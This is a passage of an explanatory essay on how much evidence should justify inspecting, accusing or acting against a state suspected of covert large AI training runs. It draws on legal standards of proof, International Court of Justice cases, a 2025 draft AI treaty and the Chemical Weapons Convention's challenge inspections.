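# Evidentiary thresholds for investigating suspected covert AI training runs under an international agreement

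## What a covert training run is and what "enough evidence" can mean

A covert training run is a large AI computation that an international agreement forbids, or requires states to declare, and that someone hides from the other parties. No agreement limiting AI training exists, but researchers have drafted some. Under any of these drafts, one party will eventually suspect another on evidence that falls short of proof. The parties then need a rule for how much evidence justifies a question, an inspection, an accusation or a penalty. Lawyers call such a rule an evidentiary threshold.

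### Training, chips and compute

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually continue with fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. All of these count as training runs because they change the weights. Using a finished model does not change its weights, but it happens on the same chips in the same buildings, which causes much of the difficulty with evidence.

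The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the amount used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than 2,800 years to do this, and ten thousand chips would take about three and a half months. A developer who wants a run of this size therefore needs a data centre, which is a building full of chips with fast connections between them, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a small town.

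People worry about what a finished model can do, but proposals limit training compute, mainly because nobody can inspect the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Compute is also easier to track than algorithms, which are ideas, or data, which is easily copied. Advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and inspectors can count them. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so a compute threshold (a number of FLOP above which an agreement requires monitoring of a run, or forbids it) is a tolerable stand-in for a limit on capability. The most detailed draft, from 2025, has one threshold for monitoring and another for prohibition. As methods improve, however, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a threshold that was cautious when the parties signed may be lax a few years later.

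### What governments have agreed so far

Some domestic laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and puts extra duties on the developer. But the Act does not cap training compute or give any state the right to inspect another.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, have a dialogue on AI. After President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold formal talks on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on a channel for communicating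 about AI incidents and on further rounds of what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next round was due by November.

There is no confirmation that that round took place, and no word of a result. Only UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave an exact date, 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, described the meeting as upcoming. The plans were modest in any case. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, describes an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

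After the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that the two leaders were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

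None of this limits training. One side could use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, but the other would have no obligation to answer. Washington's only measures to slow Chinese training are its own export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened these again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even the more ambitious agenda in the Caixin piece concerns what developers must do after training, before they release a system.

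### Trigger, finding and response

Suppose an agreement existed, and analysts in one member state noticed a new windowless building in satellite images of another member's territory. The building stands next to an electrical substation, has far more cooling than a warehouse needs, and isn't on any list of declared data centres. Is this enough evidence?

How much evidence is enough depends on which of three decisions the member states are making: whether to investigate (the trigger), whether to conclude that a violation occurred (the finding), or what to do about it (the response). The pictures are probably enough for the trigger, because if the building turns out to house a bitcoin mine, the host has lost only a few days and a little privacy. They are nowhere near enough for a finding. Even a photograph of ten thousand AI chips inside would not settle the matter, since the chips might have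 spent the whole year running finished models for paying customers. The inspectors would need evidence about what the chips computed, such as logs or staff testimony. If the response is, say, to cut the host off from all further chip supplies, a mistake would punish a state that complied with the agreement and give it a good reason to leave.

The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before someone may take a given decision, should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It should therefore usually rise at each step, but a response that is easy to undo can require less evidence. If a suspected run could finish within weeks, the other parties might reasonably demand that the host switch the chips off until inspectors arrive, on weaker evidence than they would want for a formal finding. A state that fears spurious accusations will object, with some justice, because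 a rival could use repeated "temporary" shutdowns to hold back its industry. How to weigh that danger against the danger of arriving too late is a central disagreement that no legal formula removes.

Mistakes come in two kinds. A false alarm is the suspicion of a party that complied. A missed violation is a failure to detect one that did not. With a given body of evidence, a stricter standard buys fewer false alarms at the price of more missed violations, and only better evidence reduces both. (How far a particular observation should move anyone's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, that is, how many times more probable the observation is if a violation occurred than if it did not.)

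At the trigger stage, the voting rule can matter as much as the standard of evidence. Arms control treaties provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a declared or undeclared site that one party requests because it suspects a violation. Under a red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead unless a council votes to stop it, while a green-light rule requires the council to vote to approve it. Suppose that on a council of forty, ten members find the satellite pictures persuasive, ten find them worthless, and twenty abstain to avoid offending anyone. If each rule requires a majority of the whole council, the inspection goes ahead under the red-light rule but not under the green-light rule, even though the evidence is the same. The way a treaty counts abstentions can therefore make a standard that is low on paper high in practice.

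Much of the evidence at this stage would come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The term entered treaties with the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification. The state with the best evidence for an accusation often cannot show it without revealing its collection methods, so the other members of the council must decide how far to trust a summary.

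### The ladder of legal standards

Lawyers have names for different strengths of evidence, and drafters of a new agreement would almost certainly borrow from them. The usual ones, from weakest to strongest, are these.

| Standard | What the decision-maker must be able to say | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, and not just a hunch, point to a possible violation | Police stops in the United States |
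| Reasonable grounds | The facts would lead a sensible person to believe that it happened | UN commissions of inquiry; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not that it happened | Ordinary civil suits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable that it happened | American civil cases with grave stakes, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital |
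| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation is left | Criminal convictions |

Only the balance of probabilities translates naturally into a number, a probability above one half. Courts generally refuse to put percentages on the other standards. "Reasonable grounds" is especially imprecise. Most lawyers place it somewhat below the balance of probabilities, but the wording leaves this unclear.

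The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, applies a higher standard of proof at each stage of a case. Its statute requires "reasonable grounds to believe" for an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" for sending the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. In 2009 its pre-trial judges left genocide out of the warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's material. The Appeals Chamber reversed them the following year because they had demanded at the warrant stage what the statute requires only for a conviction, and a second warrant soon added the charge. Requiring proof of illegal training before allowing an inspection would be the same mistake, and if experienced judges can make it, a council of diplomats presumably can too.

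### Grave charges before the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Its Statute sets no standard of proof, so the Court has had to work one out case by case.

The International Court of Justice decided the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty people died. One of Britain's theories was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the Court answered that such a serious charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". Britain also argued that Albania must have known of the mines, whoever laid them. Britain had no direct proof of this and could hardly have had any, since Albania controlled the coast.

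The Court's treatment of this problem is the part of the case most relevant to hidden data centres. The Court refused to presume that a state knows of everything on its territory or to shift the burden of proof to Albania. But it held that when another state's exclusive control of a place keeps a victim from getting evidence, the victim may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It inferred that Albania knew of the mines because Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts there would have noticed the minelaying. It therefore held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

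The Court relaxed the kind of evidence it would accept from accusers who are denied access, but it did not lower the standard of proof. The inferences must still leave "no room for reasonable doubt". For an undeclared data centre, this means that power bills, chip shipments and cooling equipment could in principle prove a covert training run without any log files, but only if together they exclude the innocent explanations.

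*Corfu Channel* also bears on how accusers gather evidence. After the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as proof. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, but still relied on what the sweep had found. If a state hacked into a foreign data centre to copy its logs, a court might similarly rule the intrusion unlawful but rely on the logs.

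The Court did not relax its standard in later cases. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian installations as a response to, among other things, a mine that had damaged an American frigate. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that the Court had still not said what its standard was. A state that responds with measures milder than force also bears the risk of being wrong, because under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it breaks the law itself if the violation it retaliates against never happened.

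The fullest statement came in 2007, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, where Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court said that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", both that the acts occurred and that they are attributable to the state. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that the evidence did not show that the genocide was attributable to Serbia. For the lesser charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, the Court required only a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, and it ruled against Serbia. The wording of an obligation therefore affects how hard a breach is to prove. Accusing a government of secretly training a forbidden model is much more serious than accusing it of failing to declare a building or stop a company, and an agreement that includes these lighter duties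 gives an accuser a breach it can realistically prove.

The judgment is less encouraging about withheld evidence. Serbia had submitted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the Court to order the full text or else to draw its own conclusions from the refusal. The Court did neither, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other material, above all from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, objected strongly in dissent. An accuser in a dispute over AI training would have no such archive, and the decisive records would be on the accused's servers. To avoid relying on a court's discretion, the parties could make withholding a large data centre's logs a violation of the agreement in itself. The accuser would then have to prove the refusal rather than the training run.

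## The draft AI agreement of 2025 and its test of "credible information"

The most detailed draft of an agreement on AI training already contains some of these lighter duties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and describe their numbers as guesses, but the text is specific enough to show where efforts to act on a suspicion would stall.

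### Limits on training and a register of chips

The draft bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Llama run, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used 36 times that much. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute developers were using for models near the frontier in 2025, to allow for better training methods. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval.

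The draft also bans post-training, which is any further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP. It has this separate limit because developers have published the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can recall those files. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran for how long cannot tell whether a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP started from random weights, which may be lawful, or from an existing model, which is unlawful.

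The draft also requires a register of chips. Any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must be housed in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments have 120 days to register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also announce each planned transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead.

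The register is more useful to an accuser than the training limits, because inspectors who find forty H100s in an unlisted building have found a violation, whatever the chips were computing. Undeclared buildings are still harder for an accuser than declared sites, where nobody has to prove a violation. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the chips at a declared site are not training something forbidden, the operator must switch them off.

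### From a question to an inspection

Suppose the windowless building from the opening example is in China and the analysts are American. (The reverse case works the same way.) Under Article XI, the United States notifies China of its concern and informs the coalition's Executive Council and the head of the technical body. It needs no particular evidence to do this. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure, allows ten days for clarification, and they suspect that even five may be too many.

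They have reason to, because by their calculation 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, so a site of that size could finish a forbidden run before the acknowledgement was due. The United States can save some time by requesting an inspection at once, because Article X does not require the exchange of letters first.

Article X, which is based on the chemical treaty's clause on challenge inspections, allows an inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". The Executive Council considers the information and may ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter. It has no deadline for deciding. Once it calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. This would make it hard to remove racks of chips but would not stop anyone from sending model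 weights over a cable. Both the host and the accuser must accept the inspectors, who come from lists agreed beforehand and may share only information relevant to the agreement.

No state has to admit more than twenty challenge inspections a year. This limit protects states from harassment, but it also affects how much evidence an accuser will want, whatever the text requires, because governments will save a limited number of inspections for their strongest suspicions. The limit may also conflict with another part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre, to make sure that none of them conceals one. China has dozens of smelters, so inspecting them all would exceed a year's allowance if the visits counted as challenge inspections. The draft does not specify whether they would.

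After the inspection, the council decides whether China broke the agreement. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require China to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions under Article XII. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. But a state may also take Protective Actions without any recommendation if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to.

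### Two undefined phrases

Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, but neither "credible information" nor "credible evidence" is among them. In the appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues write that once a facility is found to use an unusually large amount of power, it should be straightforward to inspect it in person. The standard they have in mind for inspections is apparently close to reasonable suspicion. The draft also uses "credible information" to decide which whistleblowers deserve protection. This also suggests a low standard, because a high one would leave honest informants unprotected if they turned out to be mistaken.

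The draft gives no such clue to what counts as "credible evidence", its test for using force. Both tests use the word "credible". A lawyer might argue that "evidence" has to be something others can examine, while "information" can include a tip from a good source. Even if that is right, a government that wants to destroy a data centre will certainly claim that its satellite pictures are both. The wording of the two tests should differ much more, since one allows an inspection and the other an air strike.

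Article XII requires evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and an aim is hard to prove. Article II removes most of this difficulty. If AI development breaks the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". For example, a company might secretly use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation model because it doesn't want to share its data with inspectors. It would still be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the text gives it no way to rebut the assumption.

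The presumption has some justification. The prosecutor in the al-Bashir case struggled to establish intent, and an accuser outside a foreign data centre would find it harder still. A developer might also produce something dangerous without meaning to. Ignoring the developer's intent seems reasonable for an order to stop a run but much less so for a military strike, because intent separates the translation company from a government racing to build superintelligence.

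The presumption does not help an accuser show that a run took place. It also does not cover failure to register chips, which breaches Article V rather than Article IV, so a state that has found only a hidden cluster would still have to show what the cluster was for. It is unclear whether the presumption applies to a developer who merely fails to report a permitted run. Sixteen H100s pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so on a broad reading of "limits" it could cover a careless university laboratory.

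### Who decides

The voting rules make the undefined phrases matter less for inspections and more for force.

| Decision | Evidence the draft requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| To ask for clarification | None specified | Any party |
| To inspect | "Credible information" | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| To find a violation | None specified | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| To use force | "Credible evidence" | Any party, with a council review afterwards |

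The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, so each can block an inspection of itself. Even an excellent definition of "credible information" would change little between these two countries, since the suspected country would help decide whether the information met it. Other countries have no such veto, so inspections of them could go ahead whenever the United States and China agree.

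In an earlier version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article III* set up a fifteen-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council would vote on substantive matters if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours. *Article X* used the same "credible information" test but required only a majority of the council to approve an inspection. This was still a green-light rule, since an accuser needed eight votes, but no state could block an inspection alone.

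Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the smaller council. Fewer members can change the rules faster, and no agreement would work without these two countries. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that the council may "ultimately" have no other members, and describes it as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could arbitrate between, say, India and France, but it could not act in a dispute between its only two members.

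A state can use force without a vote. If China vetoed the inspection, the United States would have no right under the agreement to enter the building, but it could claim a right to destroy it. Article XII requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the state must first try sanctions, an appeal to the Security Council or similar measures. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it can rule against the United States or China only if the country that acted consents.

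Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit rules at least deter cheating and make abuse easier to recognise. They hope the deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting. That is a fair defence of writing the rules down, but where one side has a veto, there may never be a ruling. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States have long disputed whether this covers attacks that are merely expected, and a training run is at most a step towards a danger. After *Oil Platforms*, it is hard to imagine the International Court of Justice accepting "credible evidence" as sufficient.

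The draft partly compensates for the veto. The United States and China each run their own verification effort through their intelligence services, and the technical body must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. All parties also promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. China could therefore veto the inspection but could not lawfully disguise the cooling towers. These rules would help the United States learn about the outside of the building, but not about the chips inside. The veto would not be a violation, because the agreement gives China the right to vote against an inspection.

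A simple fix would be to drop the vote but keep the limit, so that each power could inspect the other up to twenty times a year on whatever evidence it found sufficient. The limit would contain the harassment that the vote is presumably meant to prevent. There is some precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, which Scher and colleagues cite for its hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Neither Washington nor Moscow needed the other's vote for those inspections, though most took place at declared sites.

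### Other proposals

Other proposals are at least as vague about the evidence needed for an inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. States would have to "investigate credible threats" and report anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. These duties concern individuals and groups, so they fit a rogue company better than a government hiding its own project. The parties would only promise to negotiate a protocol for outside investigators and the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty. The United States and China could each veto Security Council action on a complaint.

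Two details of Miotti's text would affect what an accuser has to prove. He bans possessing and using a forbidden system as well as developing it, so an accuser could rely on the model itself without showing who trained it or when, but would still have to show how much compute the training took. He also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and an accused state could argue that these operations don't count. The 2025 draft prevents this argument by converting operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counting them all as they are, whichever gives the higher figure.

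*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is more cautious and perhaps closer to what the two governments could discuss. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, ask how goals for AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with the authorities and industry.

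Verification that starts from a government's claims changes who has to produce the evidence. Suppose a government claims that a particular data centre did no training above 10²² FLOP in March. The other side can test that claim without first assembling a case for suspicion, and a failed test is itself a reason to investigate. This could make "credible information" much less important at declared sites. It would help less with a building whose existence the government denies, because the government would have made no claim about activity there for the other side to test.

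Work on detection often does not address what to do with a result. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detecting a violation and lists the omission of a response among its limitations. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Why better monitoring may not produce agreement

Inspectors can also be spies, which is the most obvious reason for a state to want a veto. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that the demand for assurance and the fear of espionage reinforce each other. He describes a more modest agreement than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but would not cap them. The purpose is to give each other warning.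 He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that hopes to win outright has no reason to reveal its progress.

The argument begins with a problem described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Missile silos are separate from civilian industry, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between silos and fermenters because they are easy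 to see but have many legitimate uses.

Better analysis gets more information from less data, but Daley objects that it also reveals more secrets in the same data. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A state that hands over data today must also consider what its rival's AI systems will be able to infer from it in ten years.

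Some uncertainty will always remain, and no instrument can determine how much is acceptable. Here Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Governments have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Domestic opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable method of evasion as proof that it can't be verified. The parties then demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. That fear leads them to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty for the opponents to cite.

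This could easily happen to "credible information". A state that fears spies will insist on strong evidence before it admits inspectors, and its rival, which cannot get strong evidence from outside, will ask for more access to obtain it. Daley offers a plausible mechanism and some historical evidence, but does not measure how strong the effect would be. START I shows that two hostile powers can accept a great deal of inspection. This counts against his argument, but less than it first appears to, because the treaty dealt with missiles, which are at the easy end of his comparison.

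Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate information about whether a state is complying from everything else the monitors might learn, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He admits it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants experts to test the proposed methods of evasion under assumptions agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that sceptics have to cite tested risks rather than imagined ones. He wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies from both sides to begin joint trials before negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not break it.

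He adds that an agreement needs monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. His trigger is no more precise than MIRI's, since monitors would request managed access (entry under rules that let the host shield its secrets) when "evidence suggests noncompliance". But a vague trigger does less damage if it leads to a closer inspection than if it leads to a cyberattack. Graduated consequences would give a government with only a suspicion and a few satellite pictures an option between ignoring them and attacking the facility.

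## The Chemical Weapons Convention's unused challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took their inspection procedure, gives a government with only a suspicion an option between staying silent and attacking. The treaty has been in force since April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit sites that governments have declared. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The state making the demand needs very little evidence, yet no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in more than 29 years.

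### From a question to a request

An accuser may begin by writing to the state it suspects. Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires the accused state to answer within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt. The accuser can also send its question through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which can have experts examine the reply. If the doubt remains after sixty days, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the members.

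These steps are optional. Article IX says only that members "should, whenever possible" try to clear up a doubt among themselves first, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that an accuser may skip this. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries, many of them officials, worked through a fictional inspection. They thought many governments would take a challenge without prior consultation as a "slap in the face", but noted that consulting first gives a violator time to remove the evidence.

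The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provisions the accuser thinks the host has violated, and the observer the accuser wants to send. It must also contain "all appropriate information" behind the concern. According to the American analysis, the word "appropriate" allows the accuser to leave out sensitive intelligence. The accuser can also withhold the location until shortly before the inspectors travel. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete, and helps the accuser complete it if necessary, but does not assess whether the evidence is convincing.

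The procedure sets no standard of proof. Members must refrain from "unfounded" requests, so an accuser needs some basis, but Tucker's experts concluded that a "concern" was enough and that the supporting detail could fall far short of an airtight case. The threshold is therefore about reasonable suspicion, and perhaps lower.

### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

The Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, but their seats still count towards the total. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection, so nine abstentions or absences are enough for it to go ahead. If the treaty had instead required the council to approve the inspection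 by two thirds of all members, its usual threshold for matters of substance, the accuser would have needed 28 votes in favour.

Absences are quite likely. Tucker notes that many delegates were based in Brussels rather than The Hague and might not get instructions from their capitals in time. If the council does not meet within twelve hours, the inspection goes ahead.

This red-light rule was a compromise that gave the United States and its allies on the issue most of what they wanted. By the American account, they had wanted inspections to be automatic, while some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place.

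The grounds for stopping an inspection matter as much as the vote. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman et al., 1995), a law article written before the Convention came into force, explains that a request is frivolous if it concerns minor irregularities or is excessively technical, and abusive if the concern is artificial or the accuser means to harass. Neither test depends on whether the accusation is probably true, so a government that sincerely suspects a serious violation passes both even if its evidence is thin.

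The 2025 AI draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this arrangement, since its council must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft adopts the challenge inspection but omits the voting rule that makes it hard to block.

### Up to five days before entry

The Convention's Verification Annex sets out the detailed timetable in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts. For an undeclared site, the timetable is as follows.

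| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The host takes the team to the edge of the site | 36 hours after landing |
| The host lets the team in | 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to base |
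| The team submits its final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. Much of that time is for negotiating the perimeter, the line around the area open to inspection. The accuser proposes a line at least ten metres outside any building. The host may propose another, but it must enclose the whole requested area. Tucker's experts saw that a host could exploit a larger area to keep the inspectors further from a sensitive building while they waited, or to give itself more places to hide whatever it had moved. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line applies.

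While they wait, the inspectors can film the exits, search departing lorries, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to fifty metres wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars. At a trial inspection of a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large lorries carrying drums. That was sensible because the equipment in a nerve agent plant is too large to remove in a car. But a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The 2025 draft allows searches of people as well as vehicles.

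Delay is also more harmful in the AI case. Under the Convention, inspectors should reach the perimeter of a declared site within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours. An undeclared site, where a violation is more likely, can stay closed four times as long, or four and a half days. Traces of a chemical agent may survive scrubbing for that long. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100 chips could complete three forbidden training runs in the same period, and an operator could delete all the logs in minutes. The draft's 24-hour limit is a clear improvement.

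### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over managed access to each building. Part X lists ways the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and turn off devices that display data. It may also restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, let inspectors choose only a certain number of rooms to enter, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site.

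In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the convention. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look through a doorway. The host may not use managed access to conceal a violation, and according to Gualtieri and colleagues, the restrictions no longer apply once inspectors find evidence of one.

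Switching off the computer screens at a chemical plant hides production schedules and perhaps a trade secret, but inspectors can still see the reactors and pipes. At a data centre, everything that distinguishes a forbidden training run from permitted work is on the computers, so an AI agreement that copied this list word for word would let the host hide the evidence by switching them off. The agreement would need to specify which records the host may never withhold, such as chip utilisation over the past months, and which it may, such as the model's code.

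### A verdict the council may not give

The Convention is very precise about what triggers an inspection but rather vague about how a violation is determined. The final report contains the inspectors' findings and their assessment of how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then has to "address" whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty, and whether the accuser abused its right. According to the American analysis, addressing a concern does not mean deciding it. Some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself, which the wording allows.

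The treaty is more definite about accusers. If the council finds that a request was abusive, which Tucker reports would take a two-thirds vote, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. So the treaty admits almost any request and relies on a penalty afterwards to discourage abusive ones. The penalty is mild, because a large state could easily pay for thirty inspectors' flights and hotel rooms. The clause covers only bad faith, so an accuser who makes an honest mistake should owe no money.

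### The fictional factory

The scenario discussed at Tucker's workshop, written by one of its organisers, a US Defense Department official, shows how little evidence the organisers thought a government might act on. In it, the fictional Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, a revolutionary state on poor terms with Washington, has a large undeclared chemical complex. An American paediatrician returns from aid work there and reports that a worker from the complex, whose name she never learned, told her that one plant was making "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has also intercepted a telephone call in which two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, including an ingredient of nerve agents. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

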